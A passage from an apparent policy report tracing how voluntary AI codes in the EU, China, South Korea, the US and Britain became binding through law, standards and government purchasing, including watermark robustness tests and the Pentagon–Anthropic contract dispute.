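The labelling code followed the same model with a broader group of companies. Article 50 of the Act requires generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can detect, and requires labels on deepfakes and on some AI-written text about matters of public interest. Six independent experts led the drafting, according to CEPIS's *European Commission Publishes Final AI Content Labelling Code of Practice*, and the final text came out on 10 June 2026, less than two months before the duties began. More than 180 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Generative systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of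 the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

Like the general-purpose code, the labelling code is a recognised compliance route, and signing is optional while marking is not. Its difficulty is technical. The Act asks for marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, and no single technique yet achieves all four. The code therefore does not prescribe one, and providers test their marks by their own methods until common benchmarks exist. In an updated version of their paper, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tried four watermarking systems, generating five outputs with each and then making everyday edits:

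| Type of output | Marks detected before edits | Marks detected after edits |
|---|---|---|
| Text and audio | 9 of 10 | 1 of 20 |
| Images and video | 10 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

Paraphrasing a text or changing the speed of a recording usually defeated the detector. The test was very small and relied partly on stand-ins for commercial products, but the gap is large. A company that marks its chatbot's text can say it followed the code, even though anyone who asks another chatbot to summarise that text may remove the mark by accident. Without an agreed threshold, an enforcer will struggle to say that such a mark is too weak.

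### Who should write the detail

The objection to supervisory guidance is more serious for these codes, because unelected people chose what the most powerful AI companies should do. The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include threats to fundamental rights, public health and society as a whole. The code's drafters picked four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Whatever the merits of those four, ranking them above the rest was a political decision. Signatories consider discrimination and mass surveillance only as part of a wider search for other risks. Some campaigners thought the drafts diluted the protection of fundamental rights.

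Critics also disagreed about who had influence over the drafting. Chatham House reports that some civil society groups accused the chairs and the AI Office of giving American technology companies privileged access. Others praised the process as open but found that its speed and technical demands kept many people out. Industry had the opposite complaint about the result, and in July 2025 the heads of large European companies asked for a two-year pause.

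Defenders of the code point out that the elected Parliament and national governments imposed the duty to manage systemic risk, and the code only describes one way to meet it. No company has to sign, the Commission and a board of national representatives judge whether the code is adequate, and the courts ultimately decide what the Act means. Legislators who agreed on the Act in December 2023 could hardly have specified tests for the models of 2026, and experts can revise a code faster than a parliament can amend a law. Chatham House adds that the process, despite its faults, gives other governments a model for deciding such questions openly.

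This defence is convincing for a company like Meta, which has the lawyers to design and justify its own approach. It is less convincing for a small provider, which in practice faces uncertainty without the code. The July amendment has also made democratic control harder to judge. Officials can no longer give a code general validity, which would have turned the experts' text into law for everyone. But that step would have needed the approval of a committee of member states, whereas the Commission now decides alone whether a code is adequate, after taking "utmost account" of the national representatives' opinion.

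### When the law comes first

The enforceable duties existed before the general-purpose and labelling codes, which filled in the details. Counting these codes as examples of voluntary codes becoming binding would make that outcome look much more common than it is. They are better evidence of how a law supports a voluntary code. Britain took just over four years after publishing its device code to pass a law based on three of its guidelines, while most of the leading Western developers signed the EU's general-purpose code within weeks, since they would have had to comply with the Act anyway.

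Once a law exists, companies can no longer prevent it, but they can still influence how officials apply it. An adequate code also removes the Commission's reason to write common rules itself. This may explain why companies that disliked the Act helped draft the code and then signed it.

The Ethics Guidelines are the only European AI code that preceded a law and supplied its content, and they did so under different conditions from the British device code. Their wording was broad, no single disaster prompted the legislation, and the EU was not a major customer for the systems it wanted to regulate. But a Commission president had publicly promised a law and stayed in office long enough to see it through. The Commission's lawyers turned the general requirements into articles, but these were still too general to apply without standards, and the high-risk duties are now waiting for those standards.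 The imprecise wording did not stop the code from becoming law, but it caused difficulty later, when companies had to work out how to comply.

Providers of general-purpose models may rely on the code that followed the law to show compliance only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. If the standards bodies include the code's measures in that standard, companies that follow them will gain a presumption of compliance, which the code cannot give. If the standard is quite different, the code will lose its legal role, and companies that built their safety procedures around it will have to decide which of its commitments to keep.

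## Chinese and South Korean codes, from 2019

China wrote much of its voluntary guide to labelling AI-generated content into a mandatory national standard, in force since September 2025. Before that, from August 2023, its arrangement was similar to Europe's, where the law requires labels and a voluntary code describes how to make them. No other voluntary AI text in China or South Korea has such a clear successor in law. Both countries also published ethics principles, but these have had little visible influence on the binding rules that followed.

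### China's ethics texts and its first binding rules

In June 2019 an expert committee linked to China's Ministry of Science and Technology published eight principles for responsible AI. They include fairness, respect for privacy and keeping AI "secure/safe and controllable", as translated by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, in *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019). *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) reports that experts expected the principles to guide scientists and lawmakers. In September 2021 the committee added ethical norms, which it presented as a detailed implementation of the principles. The norms contain no penalties or means of enforcement, according to the translators' introduction to CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021).

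The binding rules came from a different authority, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose main job is to control online content. The science ministry did not sign the first two sets of rules (Sheehan 2023, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*), but it signed the third.

| Binding rules | In force | Overlap with the ethics texts | Better-documented origin |
|---|---|---|---|
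| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | General references to fairness and transparency | A campaign against a news app; a magazine exposé |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | A general reference to ethics | Rules on online video from 2019; a report by Tencent |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | A similar clause on discrimination | The two earlier sets of rules; the launch of ChatGPT |

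The rules on recommendation algorithms go back to a dispute over Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. In 2016 its founder said that the app didn't need an editor-in-chief, because an algorithm gave readers what interested them. Chinese Communist Party newspapers attacked this view, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, according to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). Regulators had therefore decided to target recommendation algorithms more than a year before the ethics principles appeared.

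The CAC based the 2022 rules on existing laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information, and the rules do not mention the principles. Companies that break certain provisions and refuse to correct the problem face fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000). The CAC also moved away from the ethics texts in its treatment of discrimination. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) notes that the August 2021 draft barred "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final version in December did not. The committee had published its norms against bias between the two versions.

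In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps pushed riders to run red lights. Advisers on the rules told Sheehan that the resulting outcry led to a clause protecting delivery workers, whose pay and schedules depend on algorithms.

An industry pledge is a more plausible influence on these rules. In early 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include companies and universities, to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The alliance drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and spread a "positive and healthy online culture". All of these promises have counterparts in the 2022 rules, which let users switch off recommendations and delete the tags that personalise them. But the CAC had already told platforms, in a binding regulation issued in December 2019, to promote positive content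 and respect users' choices. The pledge and the regulation were developed at about the same time, so it is hard to say which influenced the other.

The central term in the rules on synthetic media, "deep synthesis", came from Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. In a May 2020 report, Tencent argued that "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term Chinese state media had never used. The party's leadership still wrote "deepfakes" when it called for regulation that December, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 used "deep synthesis" throughout. Sheehan could not establish how the term reached the drafters, and suspects that Tencent's report partly backfired, because the rules also cover AI-written text and other uses that no one would call deepfakes. This is good evidence that a non-binding text can supply the wording of a regulation, but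 Tencent's report made a policy argument and contained no commitments that could become binding.

The generative AI measures come closest to the 2019 principles. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires companies to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data, build models and provide services. The principles had asked for the removal of bias at similar stages. The science ministry signed the measures, so some influence is plausible. However, the measures cite only laws and regulations as their basis, and by 2023 many codes around the world had similar clauses.

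The ethics norms may have had more effect on rules for research. In April 2026 the industry ministry and other departments issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI. In a machine translation on the blog b2fxxx (2026), the measures' stated aims include fairness, harmony and safety, much like those in the first article of the 2021 norms. But the measures cite the party's 2022 opinions on science ethics, which cover all research, so any link to the norms is indirect.

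### How the labelling guide became a standard

On 25 August 2023 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a guide to marking AI-generated content. Companies already had to label such content under the synthetic media rules, in force since January, and the generative AI measures, in force for ten days. The synthetic media rules required a "conspicuous label in a reasonable position" on content that might mislead people, but did not define "conspicuous" or "reasonable". The guide suggested sizes, positions and file formats, but companies could comply without following it if their labels were conspicuous in some other way.

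The mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, removed much of that choice. China has both recommended and mandatory national standards, and the mandatory ones carry almost the same authority as laws, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. China's Standardisation Law forbids companies to sell products or services that fail mandatory standards. The table compares the standard with the guide as summarised in Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content*, a 2023 law blog post.

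| Feature | Voluntary guide (August 2023) | Mandatory standard (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Label on an image or video | At least 0.3 percent of the screen or 20 pixels high, preferably in a corner | Text height at least 5 percent of the shorter side, at an edge or corner; on video, from the first frame and for at least two seconds |
| Label on text | A constant notice by the output or input area, or a faint background watermark | A label in the text, or a constant notice in the interface |
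| Label on audio | A hidden watermark | A spoken label, or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code |
| Hidden watermark | Expected in images, video and audio | Allowed but optional |
| Data attached to the file | An "AIGC" field with the provider, the time and a content number | An "AIGC" field with the provider and a content number, the distributing platform and its own number, and whether AI certainly, possibly or apparently made the content |

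For a video 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, the guide accepted a caption 20 pixels high. The standard requires at least 54 pixels, which a viewer is much more likely to notice. But the guide also expected a hidden watermark in any five-second stretch of the video. Under the standard, someone who cuts the opening seconds and records the rest from a screen can end up with a copy that has neither a caption nor the data in the file. Doing this deliberately is illegal, since the synthetic media rules forbid anyone to remove labels, but the copy no longer shows who made the video.

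The binding version is therefore better at informing ordinary viewers but worse at tracing altered content. TC260 and the CAC have not explained why they made the watermark optional. Cost and technical difficulty are likely reasons. The companies concerned may also have argued for it, since large technology companies help to write such documents. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Ant Group, for example, were among the drafters of TC260's January 2026 draft guide on using AI safely, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026).

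The standard also covers more companies. The guide was for providers of generative AI, whereas the labelling rules extend to online platforms that distribute what others generate, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* (2025). The file data in the standard therefore includes the platform and a category for suspected AI content, which a social network can use when it finds signs of AI in an unlabelled video.

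The official record supports the link less strongly than the table does. The CAC issued the standard together with labelling measures in March 2025. In a statement reposted by zgm.cn (2025), it said the measures refined requirements in earlier ministry rules, and it did not mention the guide. The standard's only listed reference is a character-coding standard. Still, the guide and the standard both divide labels into visible and hidden ones, and both have an "AIGC" field with much the same layout. The field's name alone would prove little, because "AIGC" was already a common abbreviation in the Chinese industry, but the shared layout makes it very likely that the standard's drafters worked from the guide.

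The guide therefore counts as binding in law, though only its labelling method became binding, since the duty to label was already law when TC260 wrote the guide. In August 2025, TC260 again published a guide to an existing rule, this time on attaching the required data to image files, to help companies meet the new standard, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025).

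Another technical standard gained practical force without becoming mandatory. Companies must register services that can influence public opinion, and in 2023 regulators began to withhold registration from generative AI models until they were satisfied with the models' safety. That October a draft standard set out tests for models to pass before registration. According to Sheehan, each training dataset had to contain less than 4 percent objectionable content, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. Many of those prompts concerned politics and ideology. A revised version became a recommended national standard in November 2025. Following it is a recognised way for a company to meet its legal duties. In principle companies can choose another way, but a developer waiting for permission to launch has little reason to do so.

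### The safety commitments of December 2024

The alliance that drafted the 2019 pledge organised a broader one in December 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed these AI safety commitments. They promised to test their models for serious risks, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and invest in research on the risks of the most advanced systems.

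These commitments are still voluntary, and no binding Chinese rule is known to take its content from them. Some of the promises repeat existing duties, since rules from 2022 and 2023 require security assessments for services that can influence public opinion. Those assessments deal mainly with content, and no law requires developers to test whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state to improve AI ethics rules and strengthen risk assessment, but it gives the signatories no new duties.

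### South Korea's ethics standards and the AI Basic Act

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT published its AI ethics standards in December 2020. They set out three principles (human dignity, the common good and the use of technology for its proper purpose) and ten requirements, including privacy, safety, accountability and transparency. In January 2021 the start-up Scatter Lab withdrew its chatbot Lee Luda, which had made abusive remarks about minorities, and users learned that the company had trained it on their private messages. The privacy regulator fined the company about 103 million won under existing data protection law.

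South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and lending. They must also label generated content and manage the risks of high-impact systems. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only the largest models reach, must assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life.

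The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), less than a third of what Scatter Lab paid under the older law. The ministry can directly fine a company that fails to give users advance notice, or a large foreign company that fails to appoint a representative in Korea. For most other duties, it must first order the company to stop or correct the breach, and can fine it only for disobeying. A firm that sells hiring software without a plan for managing the software's risks can therefore avoid a fine by writing the plan once it is ordered to.

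The ministry has also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it does not impose fines and investigates only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. The Act is in force in December 2026, but a company that breaks it for the first time is unlikely to be fined until at least late January 2027.

South Korea's 2020 standards stayed voluntary, and their link to its binding AI Act is weak. The closest match is the Act's duty to give advance notice. The standards recommended that providers tell people beforehand how a product uses AI and what risks it carries. But the Act does not mention the standards, and its special duties for a high-impact category are much more like those in the EU's AI Act. Ethics also remains outside the binding rules, since Article 27 allows the government to publish new ethics principles but does not require companies to follow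 them.

### Trial runs or decisions already taken

One reading of these cases is that a state uses voluntary texts to try out rules before imposing them. China's labelling guide supports this reading, since companies had two years to work with it before the standard took effect, and the standard kept some parts of the guide and changed others. The CAC also asked the industry alliance to develop pledges and certificates while it was learning how recommendation algorithms worked. Sheehan describes the results as "a rough sketch" of the coming rules. However, no one has published an evaluation of the guide, so it is unclear whether companies' experience with it led to the changes.

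Alternatively, the state may have already decided to regulate, and the voluntary texts served as stopgaps or supplied detail for the binding rules. The dates support this explanation. The CAC had punished Toutiao before anyone drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms. In November 2019 it issued binding rules requiring labels on deceptive synthetic video, almost four years before the labelling guide. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee put both subjects on its list for legislation.

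The view that China's voluntary texts were trial runs for law would be stronger if China had tried a voluntary rule and then decided not to legislate, since a real trial can fail. None of the Chinese cases here fits that description. The CAC dropped only particular requirements, such as the hidden watermark. Prior decisions therefore best explain why China regulated these subjects, while the voluntary texts helped to settle how. Much of the experimenting also took place in binding rules. In April 2023 the CAC's draft on generative AI required training data and output to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. After a public debate, the final measures required companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy.

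The Korean dates are more ambiguous. Members of the National Assembly began proposing AI bills in 2020, before the ministry published its standards, and the government announced a plan for legal reforms on AI the day after. But the Act did not pass until four years later, under a different president, and it borrowed a structure that did not exist when the ministry wrote the standards. When the standards came out, the government had probably decided to legislate on AI in some form without knowing what the law would require.

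If China's 2024 safety commitments are a trial, binding rules on dangerous capabilities should follow once companies have shown that the tests work. If binding rules depend on the state deciding to act first, the commitments could stay voluntary for years, however well the companies keep them. The CAC's earlier rules all began with something that alarmed the party or the public, such as an uncontrolled news feed or a face-swapping app. No comparable event has yet pushed Chinese regulators to act on the risks the 2024 commitments cover.

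## Government purchasing rules and technical standards, 2020 to 2026

A government that buys AI can make its suppliers follow a voluntary code without waiting for legislation or a scandal. It writes the code's content into its contracts and refuses to buy from anyone who won't sign. Since 2020, American and British officials have used this method faster than most legislatures have acted. Much of what they required survived changes of government, even though a new administration can change the contracts. In the best-known dispute, the buyer used its contracts to remove a supplier's own voluntary limits.

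### From a clause to a lost contract

A buyer puts a requirement in the tender, the document that invites companies to bid. Bidders supply evidence that they meet it, such as test results or a certificate, and the buyer can reject a bid without this evidence. The requirement then becomes a term of the contract. If the supplier breaks it, the buyer can demand a correction, suspend the product or end the contract. In the United States, a supplier that knowingly lies about its compliance to get paid also risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, with damages of up to three times the government's loss.

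The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies buy through, now has a clause of this kind for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", which GSA can issue without formal rulemaking. The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or, after public comment, makes it a regulation.

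Suppose an agency places a $4 million order for a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. If an update makes the answers materially less accurate, the supplier must tell the agency within seven days. The agency can run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can stop using the chatbot at any time. If it ends the contract because the supplier broke the terms, it can charge the supplier for removing the system, up to $1 million (25 percent of the order).

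The clause applies to some companies that have no contract with the government, because the main supplier must pass terms on to subcontractors that handle government data. It does not bind developers that don't want federal business, and it does not normally cover AI that a contractor uses only for its own internal work.

### The NIST framework in federal purchasing

In January 2023 NIST published an AI Risk Management Framework at the request of Congress. NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework had become mandatory for federal agencies, but Congress kept this one voluntary. It has four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out where a system will be used and whom it could harm), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results). It sets no minimum test results, so a hospital and a bank could both follow it and accept very different error rates.

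The NIST framework entered federal rules through the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told OMB to set minimum practices for risky government uses, drawn partly from the framework. OMB set them in March 2024 and extended them to purchasing that September. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024) gave agencies until 1 November to identify their contracts for AI that affected people's rights or safety, and until 1 December to bring them into compliance. Parts of the framework therefore reached federal contracts less than two years after its release.

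The purchasing memo bound agencies, but it "does not create rights or obligations for contractors or the public". A company that ignored NIST's advice broke no rule. But an agency that has to test a system before using it needs the supplier's help, and it can require that help in the contract.

For all other AI purchases, the memo covered tenders issued from 23 March 2025. Eleven days later, the Trump administration withdrew it and issued OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The administration also replaced the March 2024 memo on how agencies use AI the same day, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

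The new memos kept more of the earlier policy than the speed of the change suggests. Contracts for "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets a loan or a benefit, must still ensure minimum risk practices. According to the National Law Review, agencies must pause or stop using high-impact systems that fall short. An agency that tests a product independently must use its own data, which the supplier should not be able to see, so that the supplier cannot tune the product to pass. Contracts must also forbid suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. The administration dropped a separate duty to identify and reduce algorithmic discrimination, and added a policy of buying American AI.

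This continuity exists because both purchasing memos carry out the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which directs OMB to make AI contracts follow government-wide guidance. A president can rewrite the terms but would need Congress to remove the instruction. The 2025 memo also relies on Trump's December 2020 executive order, which set nine principles for federal use of AI. Officials planning a purchase must look for risks to those principles.

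The connection to NIST's text has weakened, however. The 2025 purchasing memo does not name the framework, so an agency can comply with the memo without reading the framework.

The framework came closer to being a contract term in March 2026, when GSA published the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have required suppliers to provide, on request, system documentation consistent with the NIST framework. Industry objected to much of it, and in June GSA issued a new draft that sorted suppliers into four roles: developer, operator, integrator and service provider. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes these roles as aligned with the framework. The June draft defined them by reference to the framework's Appendix A, which lists the tasks involved in building and running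 AI (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026).

The final clause dropped the four roles but kept some of the framework's vocabulary. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, suppliers must pass the clause on to subcontractors that perform AI design, development, deployment, or operation and monitoring. These are the names of tasks in the framework's Appendix A. The framework has thus helped to define who has duties under the clause, but the clause does not make the framework's advice on managing risk compulsory.

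Liu expects federal purchasing to do for AI what it did for cybersecurity, because the government is already a major customer and its approval improves a company's reputation with other buyers. So far, GSA has used this leverage mainly for other purposes, such as establishing that the government owns its data. It also made concessions after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer of 2026. It narrowed subcontractors' duties, much as the chipmaker Nvidia had asked, and removed nearly all of the "unbiased AI principles" that came from a July 2025 presidential order. The March draft had named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models must not favour. The final text requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

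### Following the framework as a defence in court

Texas and Colorado gave the NIST framework a legal role without requiring anyone to follow it, as several states had done with NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to unlawfully discriminate or encourage self-harm, among other things. The state attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation the company cannot correct. A company has a defence if it finds the violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI or another recognised framework.

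That makes the framework a recognised way to comply in Texas, though the benefit is small. The law punishes intentional misconduct, and a company that set out to discriminate is unlikely to have run a careful risk programme and discovered its own violation. The defence would be more useful to a company accused on weak evidence, since its records could help show that it meant no harm. Texas also gives companies 60 days to correct a problem before the attorney general can sue.

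Colorado's defence would have been much more useful to companies. Its general AI law of 2024 required companies using AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, intentional or not. If a recruiter discovered that its screening software was rejecting qualified women and corrected the fault, it would have had a defence, provided that it otherwise followed the NIST framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. These companies also had to run a risk management programme, which the state would have judged partly against the same documents.

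The law never took effect in that form. Legislators postponed it from February to the end of June 2026, then in May replaced it with a narrower law due to start in January 2027. The new law deals mainly with telling people about automated decisions and giving them a way to challenge the result. It apparently drops the general duty of care, which leaves the defence with little use.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires

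ISO/IEC 42001, which Colorado's 2024 law named beside the NIST framework, is a voluntary standard from December 2023 for how an organisation manages AI. An organisation can pay an independent auditor to certify that it meets the standard, which is not possible with the NIST framework. To obtain a certificate, it must do the following:

- write an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it;
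- assess the risks of its AI systems, and their possible effects on people and society;
- choose controls from a list in the standard, and justify any it leaves out;
- audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what is wrong.

Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

The standard does not set how accurate, safe or fair a system has to be. Suppose a company's software for screening job applicants wrongly rejects one qualified person in five. The company can keep its certificate if it assessed that risk, decided under its own criteria to accept it, and recorded the decision. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a customer needs to check that it covers the product on offer.

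No law requires certification, and a company that loses its certificate faces no fine. The certificate becomes a condition of purchase only when a buyer asks for it in a tender. Buyers have good reason to ask, because checking a certificate takes minutes, while assessing a company's risk management takes weeks. However, the certificate does not prove that the software works.

### Two British codes

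Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in November 2021, began as a voluntary code for public bodies. It is a template in which a body describes an algorithm it uses, what the algorithm does, what data it uses and how people can appeal against its decisions. Few bodies filled it in while it was optional. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments had to use it.

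The requirement is government policy, not statute. No one can fine a department that fails to publish a record, and a citizen refused a benefit cannot sue over a missing one. It is closest to a supervisory expectation, with ministers and central officials as supervisors. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025, almost a year after the announcement. The standard affects suppliers indirectly, because a department that buys a system needs the supplier's answers to complete the record and can demand them in the contract.

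In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* for companies. Its thirteen principles cover matters such as testing models, tracking where data came from, and disposing of old models safely. The government said from the start that it would take the code to ETSI, the European standards body that had turned Britain's earlier code on connected devices into a technical standard. ETSI published a specification based on the AI code in April 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026.

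The link between the standard and the AI code is well documented because the standard keeps the code's thirteen principles. It makes them easier to check by dividing them into specific provisions, each marked as a requirement or a recommendation. The standard is still voluntary. The device code took the same route before part of it became law, but ministers had threatened from the beginning to legislate, and they have made no such threat over the AI code. For now, a buyer that wants a secure AI product can cite the standard in its tender, which is simpler than writing its own principles.

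### The Pentagon's principles

In February 2020, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted five ethical principles under which its AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" was the most concrete, since it meant people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

The Defense Department adopted its AI principles under the first Trump administration, and the Biden administration reaffirmed them in 2021. That year the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, turned them into worksheets for the companies it worked with. In January 2023 the department updated its directive on autonomous weapons to require that AI in those weapons be consistent with the principles. The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able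 to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

A directive is binding inside the department, but the secretary can change or waive parts of it, and suppliers have to follow it only if their contracts require it. The principles never became a standard clause in the department's purchasing regulations, so a later secretary could change what contracts required without repealing anything.

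In a memo dated 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Under that provision, a supplier could not forbid any lawful use. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, so the main restriction on them would be the Pentagon's own directive.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a usage policy listing what customers may not do with them. Anthropic wrote this voluntary code itself, but the code becomes binding on customers when they sign a contract that includes it. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

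According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the version of the policy for defence work already allowed more than the commercial one, including offensive cyber operations, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the department used its models, so the limits had force only because they were in the contract.

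In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended these by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI would make possible in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label that Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) describes as typically reserved for companies from countries the US views as adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models without the limits. The court found the two threats hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company endangered national security and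 the second that it was essential to it.

Anthropic refused the defence department's terms. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Its rivals OpenAI and xAI reportedly accepted the terms, according to So (2026) in *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*.

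The department made two designations under two different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results:

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law on defence purchasing | The Supply Chain Security Act |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026: for the government |
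| Main reason | The government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism | Weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

One of the three appeals judges, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. The case was still open in November, according to Krumins's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

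The government's best argument for having the final say is that voters can remove a president whose military policy they dislike but have no control over a company's usage policy. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. If every supplier attached its own limits, the armed forces would also have to work out during an operation which ones applied.

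Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, but replied that a dissatisfied buyer can buy from someone else. It had offered to help the department move to another supplier. As the Yale Journal on Regulation points out, the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels, but it invoked supply-chain law instead. This is a strong objection to the punishment, but it concedes that a buyer can reject a company's voluntary limits and go elsewhere. The California judge who ruled for Anthropic also wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier. Even a complete victory in court would not bind the Pentagon to the company's two limits, which would take an act of Congress.

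Civilian agencies did not go as far. GSA's March 2026 draft would have let the government use a supplier's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited refusals based on the supplier's own policies. Its June draft limited the licence to the purposes of each contract. The final clause still overrides any supplier terms that conflict with it, so a supplier's usage policy can only add to the government's terms.

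### Fast but fragile?

| Code | What it became | Time taken | After a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI framework, January 2023 | A source of minimum practices for agency contracts, December 2024 | Under 2 years | New memos kept most of the practices; the purchasing memo does not name the framework |
| NIST AI framework, January 2023 | A legal defence in Texas, January 2026 | 3 years | No change of governing party |
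| Pentagon principles, February 2020 | Part of the autonomous weapons directive, January 2023 | 3 years | Reaffirmed in 2021; the opposite approach to contracts in 2026 |
| UK transparency standard, November 2021 | Required of central departments, February 2024 | Just over 2 years | Kept after the 2024 election |

Two to three years is quick compared with the five and a half that Britain's device code took to become enforceable law, or the more than eight and a half that the EU's ethics guidelines will need. It is not the fastest on record, since China turned its labelling guide into a mandatory standard in two years. Purchasing as such does not explain the speed, because the Pentagon directive and the British transparency requirement are instructions that a government gave its own staff, and no one outside had to agree to them. GSA's clause for outside suppliers went through two drafts and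 about seven months of argument before the final version, which left out the most contested terms.

One purchasing rule lasted only eleven days, but AI statutes and regulations have also been short-lived. Colorado replaced its law before it came into force, and the American rule on medical algorithms will end less than two years after its main duties took effect. Purchasing terms on testing, data and security have lasted better than either, probably because any government needs them. Discrimination rules, which the two parties disagree about, disappeared. How long a rule lasts seems to depend at least as much on its subject as on its legal form.

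The Pentagon's shift from ethical principles to "any lawful use" is the strongest evidence that purchasing rules are a fragile way to make voluntary codes binding. The Pentagon made the change with one memo and no vote by legislators. Changing a statute would at least have required a public debate first.

Each OMB purchasing memo generally applies to new tenders, and to existing contracts only when the agency extends them. A code written into a contract can therefore outlast the policy behind it for the length of the contract, which may be only a year or two. Old terms are less protected from GSA's 2026 clause, because contracting officers may add it to existing contracts at their discretion.

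## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

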